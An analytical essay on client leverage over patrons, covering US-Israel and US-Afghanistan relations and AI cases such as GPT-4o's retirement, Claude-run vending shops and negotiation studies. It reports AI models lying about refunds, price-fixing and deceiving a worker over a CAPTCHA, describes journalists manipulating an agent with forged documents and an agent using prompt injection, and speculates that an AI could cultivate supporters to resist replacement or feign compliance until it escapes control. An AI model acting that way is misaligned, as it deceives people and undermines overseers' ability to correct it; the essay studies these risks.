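A client uses its patron's domestic politics when it reaches people, such as voters, donors or legislators, who can punish the patron's leader. Refusing the client then hurts the leader more than it hurts the country.

In the bargaining example from the first section, the patron had 60 without a deal and the client 10, so an even split of the gain gave them 75 and 25. Suppose that a breakdown would also bring the president lost votes and blocked bills, a loss worth 20. The country would still have 60 without a deal, but the president would bargain as if it had 40. The gain from a deal would then look like 50, and an even split of it would leave the patron with 65 and the client with 35, which is 10 more than the client got before.

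This leverage differs from the fear of blame that kept Johnson in Vietnam because the client or its friends create much of the political risk for the president. Congress turned Saigon down and backed Israel in the same months, under the same president. The difference in treatment came from the clients' support inside the United States and from what each could still do with the aid, since Israel had an army that was likely to win.

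### Presidents who refused

If domestic politics gave Israel its leverage, presidents with less to fear from voters should have found it easier to refuse. The table compares five disputes.

| President and dispute | Time to his next election | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower, early 1957: wanted Israel out of Sinai and Gaza | None, since he could not run again | Israel withdrew |
| Nixon, 1971: considered a Soviet offer on a wider settlement | About a year | Nixon let it drop |
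| Ford, 1975: reassessed relations with Israel | About a year and a half | Ford settled for a limited agreement and large commitments |
| Carter, October 1977: joined the Soviet Union in a call for a peace conference | About three years | Carter soon retreated |
| Reagan, October 1981: sold AWACS surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia | About three years | The sale went ahead |

The Senate leaders of both parties, including Lyndon Johnson, opposed sanctions on Israel, but Eisenhower prevailed. He appealed to the public on television in February 1957, and Israel withdrew in March after receiving American assurances about its shipping. He might have done the same even if he had faced another election. Little (2025), in *Making of special relationship 1957 1968*, argues that he and Kennedy cared far more about long-term stability in the Middle East than about short-run politics at home. Nixon's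 case fits the electoral explanation better. According to Catalyst's *American and Israeli Intransigence Prevented Peace in the Middle East* (2023), he called the Soviet offer a "hell of a concession" but would not risk his re-election by confronting Israel and its American supporters.

Reagan narrowly got the aircraft sale through Congress. The House rejected it by 301 votes to 111, but the law then required opponents to win both chambers, and they lost in the Senate by 52 to 48. A month later his administration signed an agreement on strategic cooperation with Israel, perhaps partly as a consolation. Carter is the exception to the pattern, because the criticism took him by surprise even though he was as far from an election as Reagan was. Distance from an election seems to help a president resist, but five cases that differ in so many other ways can't show how much.

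### Lobbying or strategy

John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, two American political scientists, made the best-known case for the power of lobbying in *The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007). They argued that neither strategic nor moral reasons could explain the scale of American support for Israel, and attributed it mainly to a loose coalition of groups and individuals who worked to influence policy.

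Critics reply that Cold War strategy would have produced much the same policy. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski made a version of this argument in *The $36 Billion Bargain* (1990). Israel had active supporters in the United States throughout the 1950s and 1960s, but aid rose steeply only after 1970, when Nixon and Kissinger came to see Israel as useful against the Soviet Union's clients. This is a good objection to any account that attributes the policy to lobbying alone. The strategic argument explains 1975 less well, because Congress had changed by then. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on the period notes that Congress played a growing role in foreign policy after the Watergate scandal. Mearsheimer and Walt accepted that Israel may have been a strategic asset during the Cold War, so 1975 is not their strongest case.

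The historian Galen Jackson, in *The Showdown That Wasn't* (2015), found that Ford and Kissinger at first wanted a comprehensive peace, and that domestic considerations played a key role in their return to step-by-step diplomacy. In his later book, *A Lost Peace*, he puts more weight on Washington's wish to push the Soviet Union out of the Middle East and calls the domestic factor "not decisive". Yaqub, in *Book Review Roundtable*, doubts that the book fully reconciles this judgement with its own evidence. That evidence includes several occasions, one in 1975, when fear of alienating pro-Israel Americans helped persuade officials to back down. Another reviewer, Alex Hobson, says that Kissinger did not want a full peace conference any more than the Israelis did and was using the prospect to frighten them.

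If Hobson is right, the senators' letter did not save Israel from a settlement that Kissinger was determined to impose. Strategy explains fairly well why Washington preferred a separate Egyptian-Israeli agreement that excluded the Soviet Union. Domestic politics seems to better explain why Ford stopped pressing, why Kissinger did not intend to carry out anything larger before 1977, and why the agreement cost the United States so much.

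### OpenAI and GPT-4o

An AI system has no voters, but today a company runs it, and outsiders can put pressure on that company. Customers can leave, investors can sell, and governments can fine the company or use measures such as export controls on its models.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some said losing it was like losing a friend. They protested online and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that paying users would get it back, and they did within a week. He also promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal.

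The users' leverage did not last. In late January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite new protests. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. It also faced lawsuits from people who blamed GPT-4o for encouraging users' delusions or suicides, so keeping the model now carried risks too.

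GPT-4o's users had enough leverage over OpenAI to save the model in August 2025, but by February 2026 they no longer did. They never had any leverage over GPT-4o itself, which made neither decision, so pleading with it would have changed nothing. GPT-4o's position was closer to Israel's than to Ford's, because it had a constituency that punished the people in charge for cutting it off. There is no sign that GPT-4o set out to win those supporters. But an AI system that wanted to avoid replacement could cultivate users who would fight for it, and the patron's domestic politics would then help it resist the people trying to control it.

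### Who could overrule an AI patron

Public pressure changes what an AI system does only if the public can influence the company and the company can change or replace the system. OpenAI, for example, had full control over GPT-4o. If a company could no longer correct its system, customers and legislators might still get its managers to promise changes, but the managers would be unable to make them.

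Control might also weaken gradually. A company could keep the formal right to shut a system down while relying on it for more and more of its work, until even a week without it would be ruinous. Customers and governments that wanted the system shut down would then have to threaten the company with something worse than that loss.

Ford cared about senators and voters because other people would enforce their decisions. If Congress voted no money, the Treasury would pay none. When he lost the election of November 1976, he left office the following January. If he could have ignored the result and spent as he liked, the 76 senators' signatures would have been little more than information about their views. An AI patron that controlled its own computers and income, and that nobody could switch off, would be in roughly that position.

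A system that expects to escape control also has a reason to be accommodating until it does. At Salzburg, Kissinger was willing to propose an overall settlement before Ford stood for election in 1976, but wanted to carry it out only in 1977. An AI system with goals of its own might likewise delay actions that people would resist, and accept correction while they could still replace it. People could infer little from its good behaviour about how it would treat them later. Any concessions they won during that period would be worth much more if they included lasting control over something the system needs.

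If several AI systems shared power and could punish one another, people could try to lobby some of them against the rest, as Rabin bypassed Ford and appealed to the Senate. But the senators had reasons to listen, including voters who cared about Israel. The AI systems would also need a reason to listen, such as goals that included people's welfare or a need for something that people controlled.

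## Claude as shopkeeper and trader, 2025: do pleading and pressure work on an AI?

A client with no allies in its patron's legislature can still appeal to the patron directly. It can plead, flatter, complain of unfair treatment or keep asking until a tired official gives in. These appeals give the patron no practical reason to agree, so they should work mainly on people who find it unpleasant to refuse. AI systems may have learned a similar reluctance from human writing, and developers also reward them for being helpful. In a few experiments in 2025, an AI system was put in charge of goods, and people tried hard to get them cheaply.

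### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal agreed to let Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run a vending machine in its newsroom. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI-run businesses, built the machine. An agent named Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, with instructions to make a profit. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the shelves, described what followed in an article that To Vima republished.

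Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of people could write to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages trying to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually announced a one-day free-for-all. Another journalist, Rob Barry, accused it of breaking a company rule he had made up about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, it cut every price to zero. Around the same time it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

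Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. For a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long then came back with a forged document saying that the business existed to bring fun to the newsroom, and forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers and stopping all for-profit sales. The two agents talked it over and accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

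Very little of this was pleading. The journalists lied about rules and forged papers, and an honest human shopkeeper who believed the papers would also have stopped charging. Claudius had nothing to lose by refusing, so the journalists didn't have the kind of leverage over it that Saigon had over Washington. They exploited the fact that it couldn't check what they told it, and they could no longer do so once it had a reliable way to ask the real owners.

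The 140 messages come closer to wearing someone down. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as the conversation filled its context window, the text a model can take in at once. If so, long pressure works on a model for a different reason than on a weary official, and a larger context window or a new conversation would fix the problem. Anthropic also said that this version of Claude had fewer guardrails than the one it offers to the public.

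### Anthropic's own shop

Earlier that year Anthropic had run a similar shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, where customers relied more on the good nature of the agent, Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius handed out discount codes on request and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, a novelty that staff had begun ordering. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

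Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of Claudius's generosity was just bad shopkeeping, since it also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15.

In the second phase, Anthropic tried to make Claudius firmer without training a new model for the job. It switched to newer versions of Claude, showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and told it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also put Seymour Cash in charge. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half after Cash arrived. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash refused more than a hundred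 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

The shop had far fewer loss-making weeks by the end. Anthropic credited the new procedures and better prompts more than Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. Several changes came at once, and staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

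As begging became less effective, customers turned to trickery. During a vote on what to call the new chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for the same name. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir had won the job of chief executive.

Much of the softness towards people who simply asked nevertheless went away after changes to the agent's instructions, tools and model.

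### Project Deal

The vending machine experiments pitted people against an AI agent. In December 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment with AI agents on both sides of each sale, described in *Project Deal* (April 2026). Claude briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

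Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

Anthropic compared the prices of the same items across all four markets. On average, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and paid $2.45 less when buying, or about 13 and 12 percent of the average price of $20.05.

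Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less. With only 69 participants, Anthropic could easily have missed a small effect.

One participant told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, which is about as close as the experiment came to pleading. In an all-Opus market, the agent, in character, called a bicycle his last hope and wiped away a tear, and the seller lowered the price from $75 to $65. In another market, a Haiku seller sold the same buyer the same bicycle for $38. No one tested the agent without the cowboy act, so the act's effect is unknown, but the $27 difference between the two sale prices suggests that the seller's model mattered more.

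People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice they were doing worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Because agents bargained only with agents, these results are evidence about unequal skill, not about whether people can plead with an AI. They still matter for people as clients, because a client that can't tell it is getting poor terms has no reason to complain or look for allies elsewhere. Saigon and Israel could do both because they knew what Washington was refusing them. People could close the gap in skill by using equally capable agents of their own, provided those agents really worked for them.

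### Friendly, angry and desperate bargainers

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues tested an agent's manner on a much larger scale, in a competition where 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. The researchers had a model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals. Dominant agents got more for themselves when they did reach a deal, but their deals created less total value for the two sides.

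The participants chose how warm or dominant to make their agents, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The agent that claimed the most value succeeded through prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that got the opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. Those agents rated it among the worst 4 percent to deal with.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose a stricter test in which researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance at exact levels and vary one at a time. They expect AI agents to keep their initial manner better than people do, and to stay dominant even when the other side appeals to their emotions. They report no new experiments, but if they are right, whoever writes an agent's instructions largely decides whether pleading will work on it.

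The direct evidence on pleading has become less encouraging over time. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), agents that pretended to be desperate improved their results by 20 percent against GPT-4. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers running on GPT-5-mini held firm against sadness and fear but made concessions to anger and disgust, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to any negative emotion. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) illustrates one way pleading can fail, with a buyer who decides that an emotional appeal is probably a tactic and answers with a low offer.

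In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) ran the most systematic of these tests. They assigned one of six emotional states to the buyer and another to the seller, and had them haggle over 350 real products. They used five models, all now old, and the buyer and seller always ran on the same model.

| Buyer's assigned state | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount in those deals |
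|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Surprised | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Sad | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 0% |

Deal rates were low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no sensible deal was possible. Sad buyers got a slightly larger discount than neutral buyers, but the difference was smaller than the variation between models, and sad buyers closed fewer than half as many deals as neutral ones. If a failed negotiation counts as no saving, happy buyers saved roughly 2.9 percent of the price per attempt, neutral buyers 1.3 percent and sad buyers 0.6 percent.

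Sellers quickly lowered their prices for angry buyers, but the buyers then rejected the offer in 87 percent of negotiations. A person could act angry and still accept a good offer, so pressure might work better on these models than the table's result for anger suggests. The prompts also told each agent how to behave, for example to show "moderate flexibility" when sad, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of an emotional appeal on the seller.

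### Refunds in a simulated shop

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending business for a year and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Some newer Claude models have been far less obliging there than Claudius was. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017 but lied to customers about refunds and took advantage of a desperate competitor, according to the business magazine Inc. In a later version with competing shops, Opus 4.7 paid no refunds for faulty goods, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer.

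The trend then reversed for one release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception in that model, although it still fixed prices with rivals. It was also a worse trader than Opus 4.7, sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepting supplier prices about twice as high. When it turned down an unethical move, it mostly reasoned about the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity.

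The hard dealing returned in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which planned to become a competitor's patron by turning him into a wholesale customer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model describing this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The next month, Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

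Some of the difference must come from the fact that Claudius dealt with real people and had milder instructions, while models in the simulation often realise that the customers are not real. But the same company's models changed from hard to soft and back within a few months under the same test, so we can't treat softness as a stable trait of AI systems, or even of Claude.

### Whether softness is leverage

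An AI system could be generous for two reasons. Training might have left it with a habit of agreeing to whatever people ask, even though the habit serves none of its goals. Or it might care how people fare.

An AI patron's habit of agreeing would be a poor source of leverage, because the patron would have good reason to get rid of it. Anthropic's experience suggests that instructions and checks would remove much of the habit before any retraining. Exploiting the habit also helps to end it, because each success reveals a weakness. Anthropic treated everything that broke in the newsroom as something to fix, so it learned what to work on from the journalists' successes. Human officials have the same incentive to stop being soft, but they can't rewrite their own instructions.

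A system that cared about people would have reason to keep that concern, and might resist further training that threatened it. Refusing someone in real need would go against that concern, so a plea could work, mainly by informing the system of the need. But people could not make it help, and it would help only as far as it cared about them. It would also have to believe them, and deceptions like forged board minutes are likely to teach an AI system to doubt what people say.

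## Afghanistan, 2001–2021: local knowledge and limited attention

People who can't persuade a patron may still have leverage if they can do something for it that it can't do for itself. The Afghan government had this kind of leverage over the United States, which overthrew the Taliban in late 2001 for sheltering al-Qaeda and stayed for twenty years. Rebuilding the country and its security forces cost Washington $145 billion, according to *Staffing the Mission* (2024), a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress set up to track the spending. In 2019 foreign donors still paid for about three quarters of Afghan public spending. Unlike Pakistan, Kabul did not control the Americans' main supply route, yet it refused much of what Washington asked, above all on corruption.

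American officials came and went too fast to follow what was happening. Afghans also knew things about their country that foreigners could not learn, and could do things there that foreigners could not do. Both problems forced newly arrived Americans to rely on their Afghan counterparts, so the two problems were easy to confuse. More staff, staying longer, would have fixed only the shortage of attention. An AI patron could add staff by running more copies of itself, so it matters how much of Kabul's leverage came from each problem.

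### An arrest that lasted a few hours

By 2009 many senior American officials thought corruption was helping the insurgents by funding them and turning Afghans against the government. SIGAR's *Corruption in Conflict* (2016) reports that an American unit tracking terrorist money found links between corrupt officials, drug traffickers and insurgents. The United States then supported an Afghan police unit for major crimes. In July 2010 Afghan investigators arrested Mohammad Zia Salehi, an aide to President Hamid Karzai. They accused him of asking for a car in return for obstructing an inquiry into New Ansari, a money-transfer firm suspected of moving billions of dollars out of the country. The Washington Times (2016) reports that Karzai ordered Salehi's release within hours.

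Washington knew a lot about this case because American investigators had helped build it. But only Afghan authorities could keep the official in jail, and overruling the Afghan president would have weakened the sovereign government the Americans were trying to create.

Karzai had strong reasons to refuse. SIGAR concluded that breaking up the corrupt networks would have removed some of the government's main supports. Barbara Elias, a political scientist at Bowdoin College, similarly argued in a 2014 essay on the blog Unredacted that American policymakers had liked Karzai for his ties to powerful local groups, then expected him to turn on those groups once he was in office. Because American troops were already protecting his government, he could disappoint the policymakers at little risk and extend his patronage networks.

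The American side was also divided. The New York Times reported that August that the CIA had been paying Salehi. Whitlock (2019) writes in *Consumed by corruption* that Karzai later admitted the agency had delivered bags of cash to his office.

Washington could still have applied pressure without relying on Karzai by revoking visas, attaching strict conditions to aid, or prosecuting corrupt Afghan officials who were also American citizens. SIGAR found that it generally did none of these. American officials feared losing access to Karzai and wanted his help with other matters, including the handover of security to Afghan forces, two long-term agreements and peace talks with the Taliban. SIGAR thinks it is impossible to know whether tougher measures would have produced reform or only reduced cooperation.

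### Kabul Bank

Kabul Bank handled the salaries of many Afghan soldiers, police and teachers. It nearly collapsed in September 2010, when depositors learned that its owners had been lending its money to themselves. An official monitoring committee later found that more than 90 percent of the loans, about $861 million, had gone to nineteen people and companies. The president's brother Mahmood Karzai was among the shareholders who borrowed from it.

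Limited attention played a part before the crash. In 2011, USAID's inspector general found that US-funded advisers at Afghanistan's central bank had seen signs of fraud and had not passed them on. Closer supervision might have caught the fraud earlier.

After the crash, more advisers would not have helped, because Karzai decided that American government advisers were no longer welcome at the central bank. He did so even though audits had found that few Afghan banks had established policies and procedures and that accounting expertise was scarce, according to Stars and Stripes' *Afghan banking authority rejects US help* (2014).

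In 2013, a special court in Kabul sentenced the bank's two main executives to five years in prison. It also convicted a group of officials of lesser offences, such as failing to report a crime, according to the Afghanistan Analysts Network. Drago Kos, who chaired the monitoring committee, called the outcome a disappointment.

Donors had more success withholding money, which they could do without anyone's permission. The International Monetary Fund had no lending programme with Afghanistan for over a year, and some donors held back aid that depended on one. The Afghan government split up the bank and agreed to cover its losses from the state budget, and the fund approved a new loan in November 2011. When Ashraf Ghani succeeded Karzai in September 2014, he reopened the case within days, and the courts lengthened the executives' sentences. Ghani wanted to be seen acting on corruption, so Washington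 got more from the change of president than from four years of asking.

### Elias's 460 requests

Disputes like these may be unrepresentative, since open quarrels attract more notice than quiet cooperation. In *Why Allies Rebel* (2020), Elias tries to count both systematically. She used thousands of American, Indian and Soviet government documents on the daily running of five wars to identify 460 specific policy requests that an intervening power had made to its local ally (Elias 2020, *Methodology*).

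| Patron and war | Period | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| United States in Afghanistan | 2001–2011 | 148 |
| United States in Iraq | 2004–2010 | 106 |
| United States in Vietnam | 1964–1973 | 105 |
| India in Sri Lanka | 1987–1990 | 80 |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan | 1978–1980 | 21 |

The requests covered matters such as corruption, drugs, development and the reach of local government. Elias coded each one by whether the ally complied fully, partly or not at all. Each outcome accounted for about a third of the requests, or roughly 150. The dissertation behind the book, *The Critical Ally*, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across the wars. The count excludes four other interventions in the book, such as Cuba's in Angola, because the book covers them only through secondary histories and outside observers.

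Elias (2020), in *Why Local Allies Defy or Comply with Requests from Intervening Allies*, names four factors that affect whether allies comply: the ally's capacity to do what the patron asked, whether the two sides' interests agreed, how much the patron depended on the ally to carry out the policy, and whether the enemy posed an acute threat. Elias argues that the effect of shared or conflicting interests depends on whether the patron could do the job itself.

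| | Patron could do it alone | Patron needs the client |
|---|---|---|
| Interests agree | Client tends to leave the work to the patron | Client tends to comply |
| Interests conflict | Client tends to comply, to avoid being bypassed | Client tends to refuse |

Suppose a reform is worth 30 to Washington but would leave Karzai 20 worse off in lost support. If Karzai alone can carry it out, Washington has to give him at least 20, and he can hold out for almost 30. Now suppose the Americans could impose the reform themselves, which would reduce their gain by 10 and leave Karzai 25 worse off, because he would lose control of how it was done. Washington would still gain 20 by acting alone, so its threat to do so is believable. Karzai would rather make the reform himself and lose 20, so Washington doesn't have to give him anything. Spatafora, reviewing the book, notes that when interests conflict,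 a patron has significant leverage only if it could act alone.

Salehi's arrest fits the bottom right of the table, since interests conflicted and Washington needed Afghan police, prosecutors and jailers. The less familiar top left covers free riding. If both governments want a road and American engineers can build it, Kabul has little reason to help. In *The USA in Afghanistan*, Elias (2020) found a pattern of this free riding in Afghanistan but not in the other wars the book covers.

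A patron can also change its position in the table. The Soviet Union made its 21 requests between 1978 and 1980, and Afghan compliance was about the same as in the other wars. *The USSR in Afghanistan* (Elias 2020) reports that in 1980 Moscow took over the Afghan state and used its own agents inside the government to carry out its wishes. Moscow no longer needed to make requests, but it still did not win the war, and its last troops left in 1989. Even so, Afghan officials' control of their own ministries protected them only while the patron respected it.

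### What the coding can and cannot show

The similar rates are good evidence that client defiance does not depend on having a patron like the United States. The Soviet Politburo had no Congress to satisfy and no free press, yet its Afghan allies defied it about as often as Karzai defied Washington. The Soviet sample is small, though. If the Afghans complied fully with 7 of the 21 requests, the underlying rate of full compliance could plausibly be anywhere between 17 and 55 percent.

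Elias could count only the requests that patrons made. If Washington wanted 150 things from Kabul, dropped 50 as hopeless, asked for the other 100 and got 33, the compliance rate would be 33 percent, but Washington would have got only 22 percent of what it wanted. Patrons may also have requested things the client was going to do anyway, which would make them look more influential than they were. The documents came from the patrons' officials, who may have counted a promise as compliance or mistaken slowness for defiance.

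A simple count also gives a minor decree the same weight as the arrest of a president's aide. As in Saigon, clients may have granted the easy requests and refused the difficult ones. "Complied in part" can include both a client that did nearly everything and one that made a token effort. A largely favourable review of *Why Allies Rebel* in *International Affairs Review* notes that Elias was looking for general trends and that local pressures can change how much a request matters to the client.

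A higher compliance rate also doesn't mean a more successful war. Elias (2020, *Conclusion*) reports that compliance had little effect on who won, partly because patrons did not always give good advice. Sri Lanka's government was strong enough to fight its insurgents and ignore India at the same time. In Vietnam, compliance rose sharply after the communists' Tet Offensive of 1968 (Elias 2020, *The USA in Vietnam*). A frightened client may cooperate more even if its patron has become no better at persuading it. But Tet also turned many Americans against the war, so Saigon had reason to fear a US withdrawal as well as the enemy, and the effects of these two fears are hard to separate.

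Walter Ladwig's findings on conditional aid, which War on the Rocks traces to cases in the Philippines, early South Vietnam and El Salvador, fit fairly well with this explanation, because a patron can withhold aid without the client's help. But the patron must be willing to see the client suffer. *Bowdoin's Barbara Elias Joins West Point Panel on Irregular Warfare* (Porter, 2022) reports that Elias told West Point cadets that "the more you invest in a local partner, the less leverage you have". She thought a smaller commitment might work better if it came with more ways to reward or coerce the ally. Biddle (2017), in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, is more doubtful about small commitments. He argues that American and local interests usually differ so much that a small effort to train and equip an ally's army usually brings a small return.

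### A quarter of a million cables

Most Americans in Afghanistan had little time to learn whom they could believe. Tours typically lasted less than a year, and SIGAR found that people took critical information with them when they left, so their successors repeated their mistakes. In written testimony to Congress, John Sopko, the inspector general, said that newcomers knew little about what their predecessors had tried, and called this an "annual lobotomy" (Sopko 2020). In a 2018 speech, he quoted John Paul Vann, an early American adviser in Vietnam, who said that the United States had one year's experience there twelve times over, rather than twelve years' experience (SIGAR 2018).

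An AI system would have much less trouble with this. In 2010 WikiLeaks began releasing 251,287 leaked cables from American diplomats, many sent within the previous few years. WikiLeaks counted about 261 million words, or just over 1,000 per cable. The blog post *One day, a monk* (2015) reproduces a book introduction in which Julian Assange, the WikiLeaks founder, put its whole diplomatic collection at 2,325,961 records and some two billion words. At that average of about 860 words per record, the leaked cables would contain 216 million words, so the WikiLeaks count seems about right.

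A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost nine years to read the cables' 261 million words. Companies charge for AI models by the token, which averages about three quarters of an English word. The cables are full of codes and abbreviations, so 400 million tokens is a reasonable estimate for their total length. At $10 per million tokens, twice what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, having a model read every cable would cost $4,000. Having it write a 100-word note on each one would add about 34 million tokens, or $1,700 at $50 per million. The total is under $6,000, and a cheaper model could do it for a few hundred dollars.

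A model that could take in a million tokens at a time would have to read the cables in about 400 batches and then work from its notes, somewhat as a new official works from a predecessor's handover file. But the notes would cover all the cables, and the model could reread any cable in seconds.

Nine analysts could have read the cables in a year for perhaps $2 million, a tiny fraction of the $145 billion spent on reconstruction, so money alone does not explain the shortage of attention. Officials needed to have the right facts in mind when they made decisions, and staff rotation prevented that more than the cost of reading did. SIGAR is unsure that longer tours would have solved this, and it argues that even the best staff could not have made up for a weak strategy or for aims that may have been out of reach.

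### What was not in the files

An attentive reader would have learned a good deal about clients from the cables. When the New York Times published some of them, its editors wrote that they revealed the motives, and sometimes the duplicity, of allies who received American aid, in a note the State Department later reproduced (U.S. Department of State, 2015). Some of what Afghans knew was private only because nobody had combined the available information, which a model could also do by comparing what one minister had told two embassies or tracing the same family through several companies.

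Other information never reached American cables because no Afghan had told an American. Only insiders knew which commander would fight, who had promised what to whom, or which of two rival elders a valley would follow. They had reasons to keep quiet or lie, since an official who explained how his ministry's bribes worked would lose his share and might be killed. Ten times as many American staff would have heard the same evasions.

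An AI patron might still learn more than the Americans did. It could speak Dari and Pashto, telephone millions of people in the same week and compare their answers. If enough people knew a secret, some would reveal it or sell it. Local knowledge, which looks like a structural source of leverage, would therefore last only where few people held it, where people had strong reasons to conceal it, or where events changed it faster than the AI could ask about it.

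Physical presence is different because no amount of reading or telephoning can replace it. American investigators could listen to Salehi's calls from a distance, but someone still had to arrest him and guard his cell.

### Hired hands and robots

AI systems already get people to do physical jobs for them. In tests before its release in March 2023, GPT-4, with some help from researchers, persuaded a worker on an errands website to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told him that it had poor eyesight. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents post paid errands, although early on far more people offered to work than agents offered jobs. The AI that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal needed a journalist to fill it.

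People who sell their labour individually have little leverage. If an AI patron wants someone to visit a warehouse and a thousand people nearby would do it for $20, nobody can hold out for $200. Karzai had much more leverage because the United States couldn't hire a different Afghan state. To get similar leverage over an AI patron, workers would have to refuse together or have skills too scarce to replace. Hiring people individually would also let the patron bypass their governments, as Moscow did when it stopped asking Afghan ministers and used its own agents.

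Robots could eventually replace even the hired hands. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, although it was not built specifically to control robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports a proof of concept in a real factory, where a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

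Even a 96 percent success rate is far too low to replace people at longer jobs. A robot that had a 96 percent chance of success at each step and could not correct mistakes would finish a twenty-step job only 44 percent of the time. Robots on a factory line also handle nearly the same parts in nearly the same places every day, while a police officer in Kandahar had to deal with armed strangers. But the factory figure still matters for AI patrons, because their most pressing physical needs would probably be factories, power stations and data centres. Some researchers are trying to estimate how soon AI systems could run these without people.

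### What people will accept

The Americans depended on Kabul largely because they wanted to leave behind a government that Afghans would accept as their own. Only Afghans could give that acceptance, however many soldiers or robots the Americans might have sent.

Kabul's position weakened when Washington's aim became withdrawal. In February 2020 the Trump administration signed a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban that the Afghan government had no part in negotiating. It promised the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners held by Kabul. Ghani objected, and in March Washington announced that it would cut $1 billion in aid. By September Kabul had freed almost all of the prisoners, although in 2010 Ghani's predecessor, Karzai, had released a prisoner against Washington's wishes. The Americans still needed Kabul to free the prisoners, but they no longer needed its government to succeed, and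 they could leave without its help. Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August 2021.

An AI patron would depend on people's acceptance only if its goals required it. It might care whether people thought their lives and institutions were legitimate, or it might just find willing people easier to deal with than resentful ones. In the second case, people's leverage would be limited by how hard it was to coerce them or do without them.

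A client also has an advantage in bargaining when it knows what it will accept and the patron does not. In the earlier example, a patron with 60 and a client with 10 could produce 100 together, and an even split of the gain gave the client 25. Suppose the patron can make one final offer. The client would take 11, but the patron thinks it might refuse anything below 25. Offering 25 gets the patron 75 for certain. Offering 11 gets it 89 if the client accepts and 60 if not, which is better on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 52 percent. An unsure patron will therefore often offer 25, when it would offer 11 if it knew the client well.

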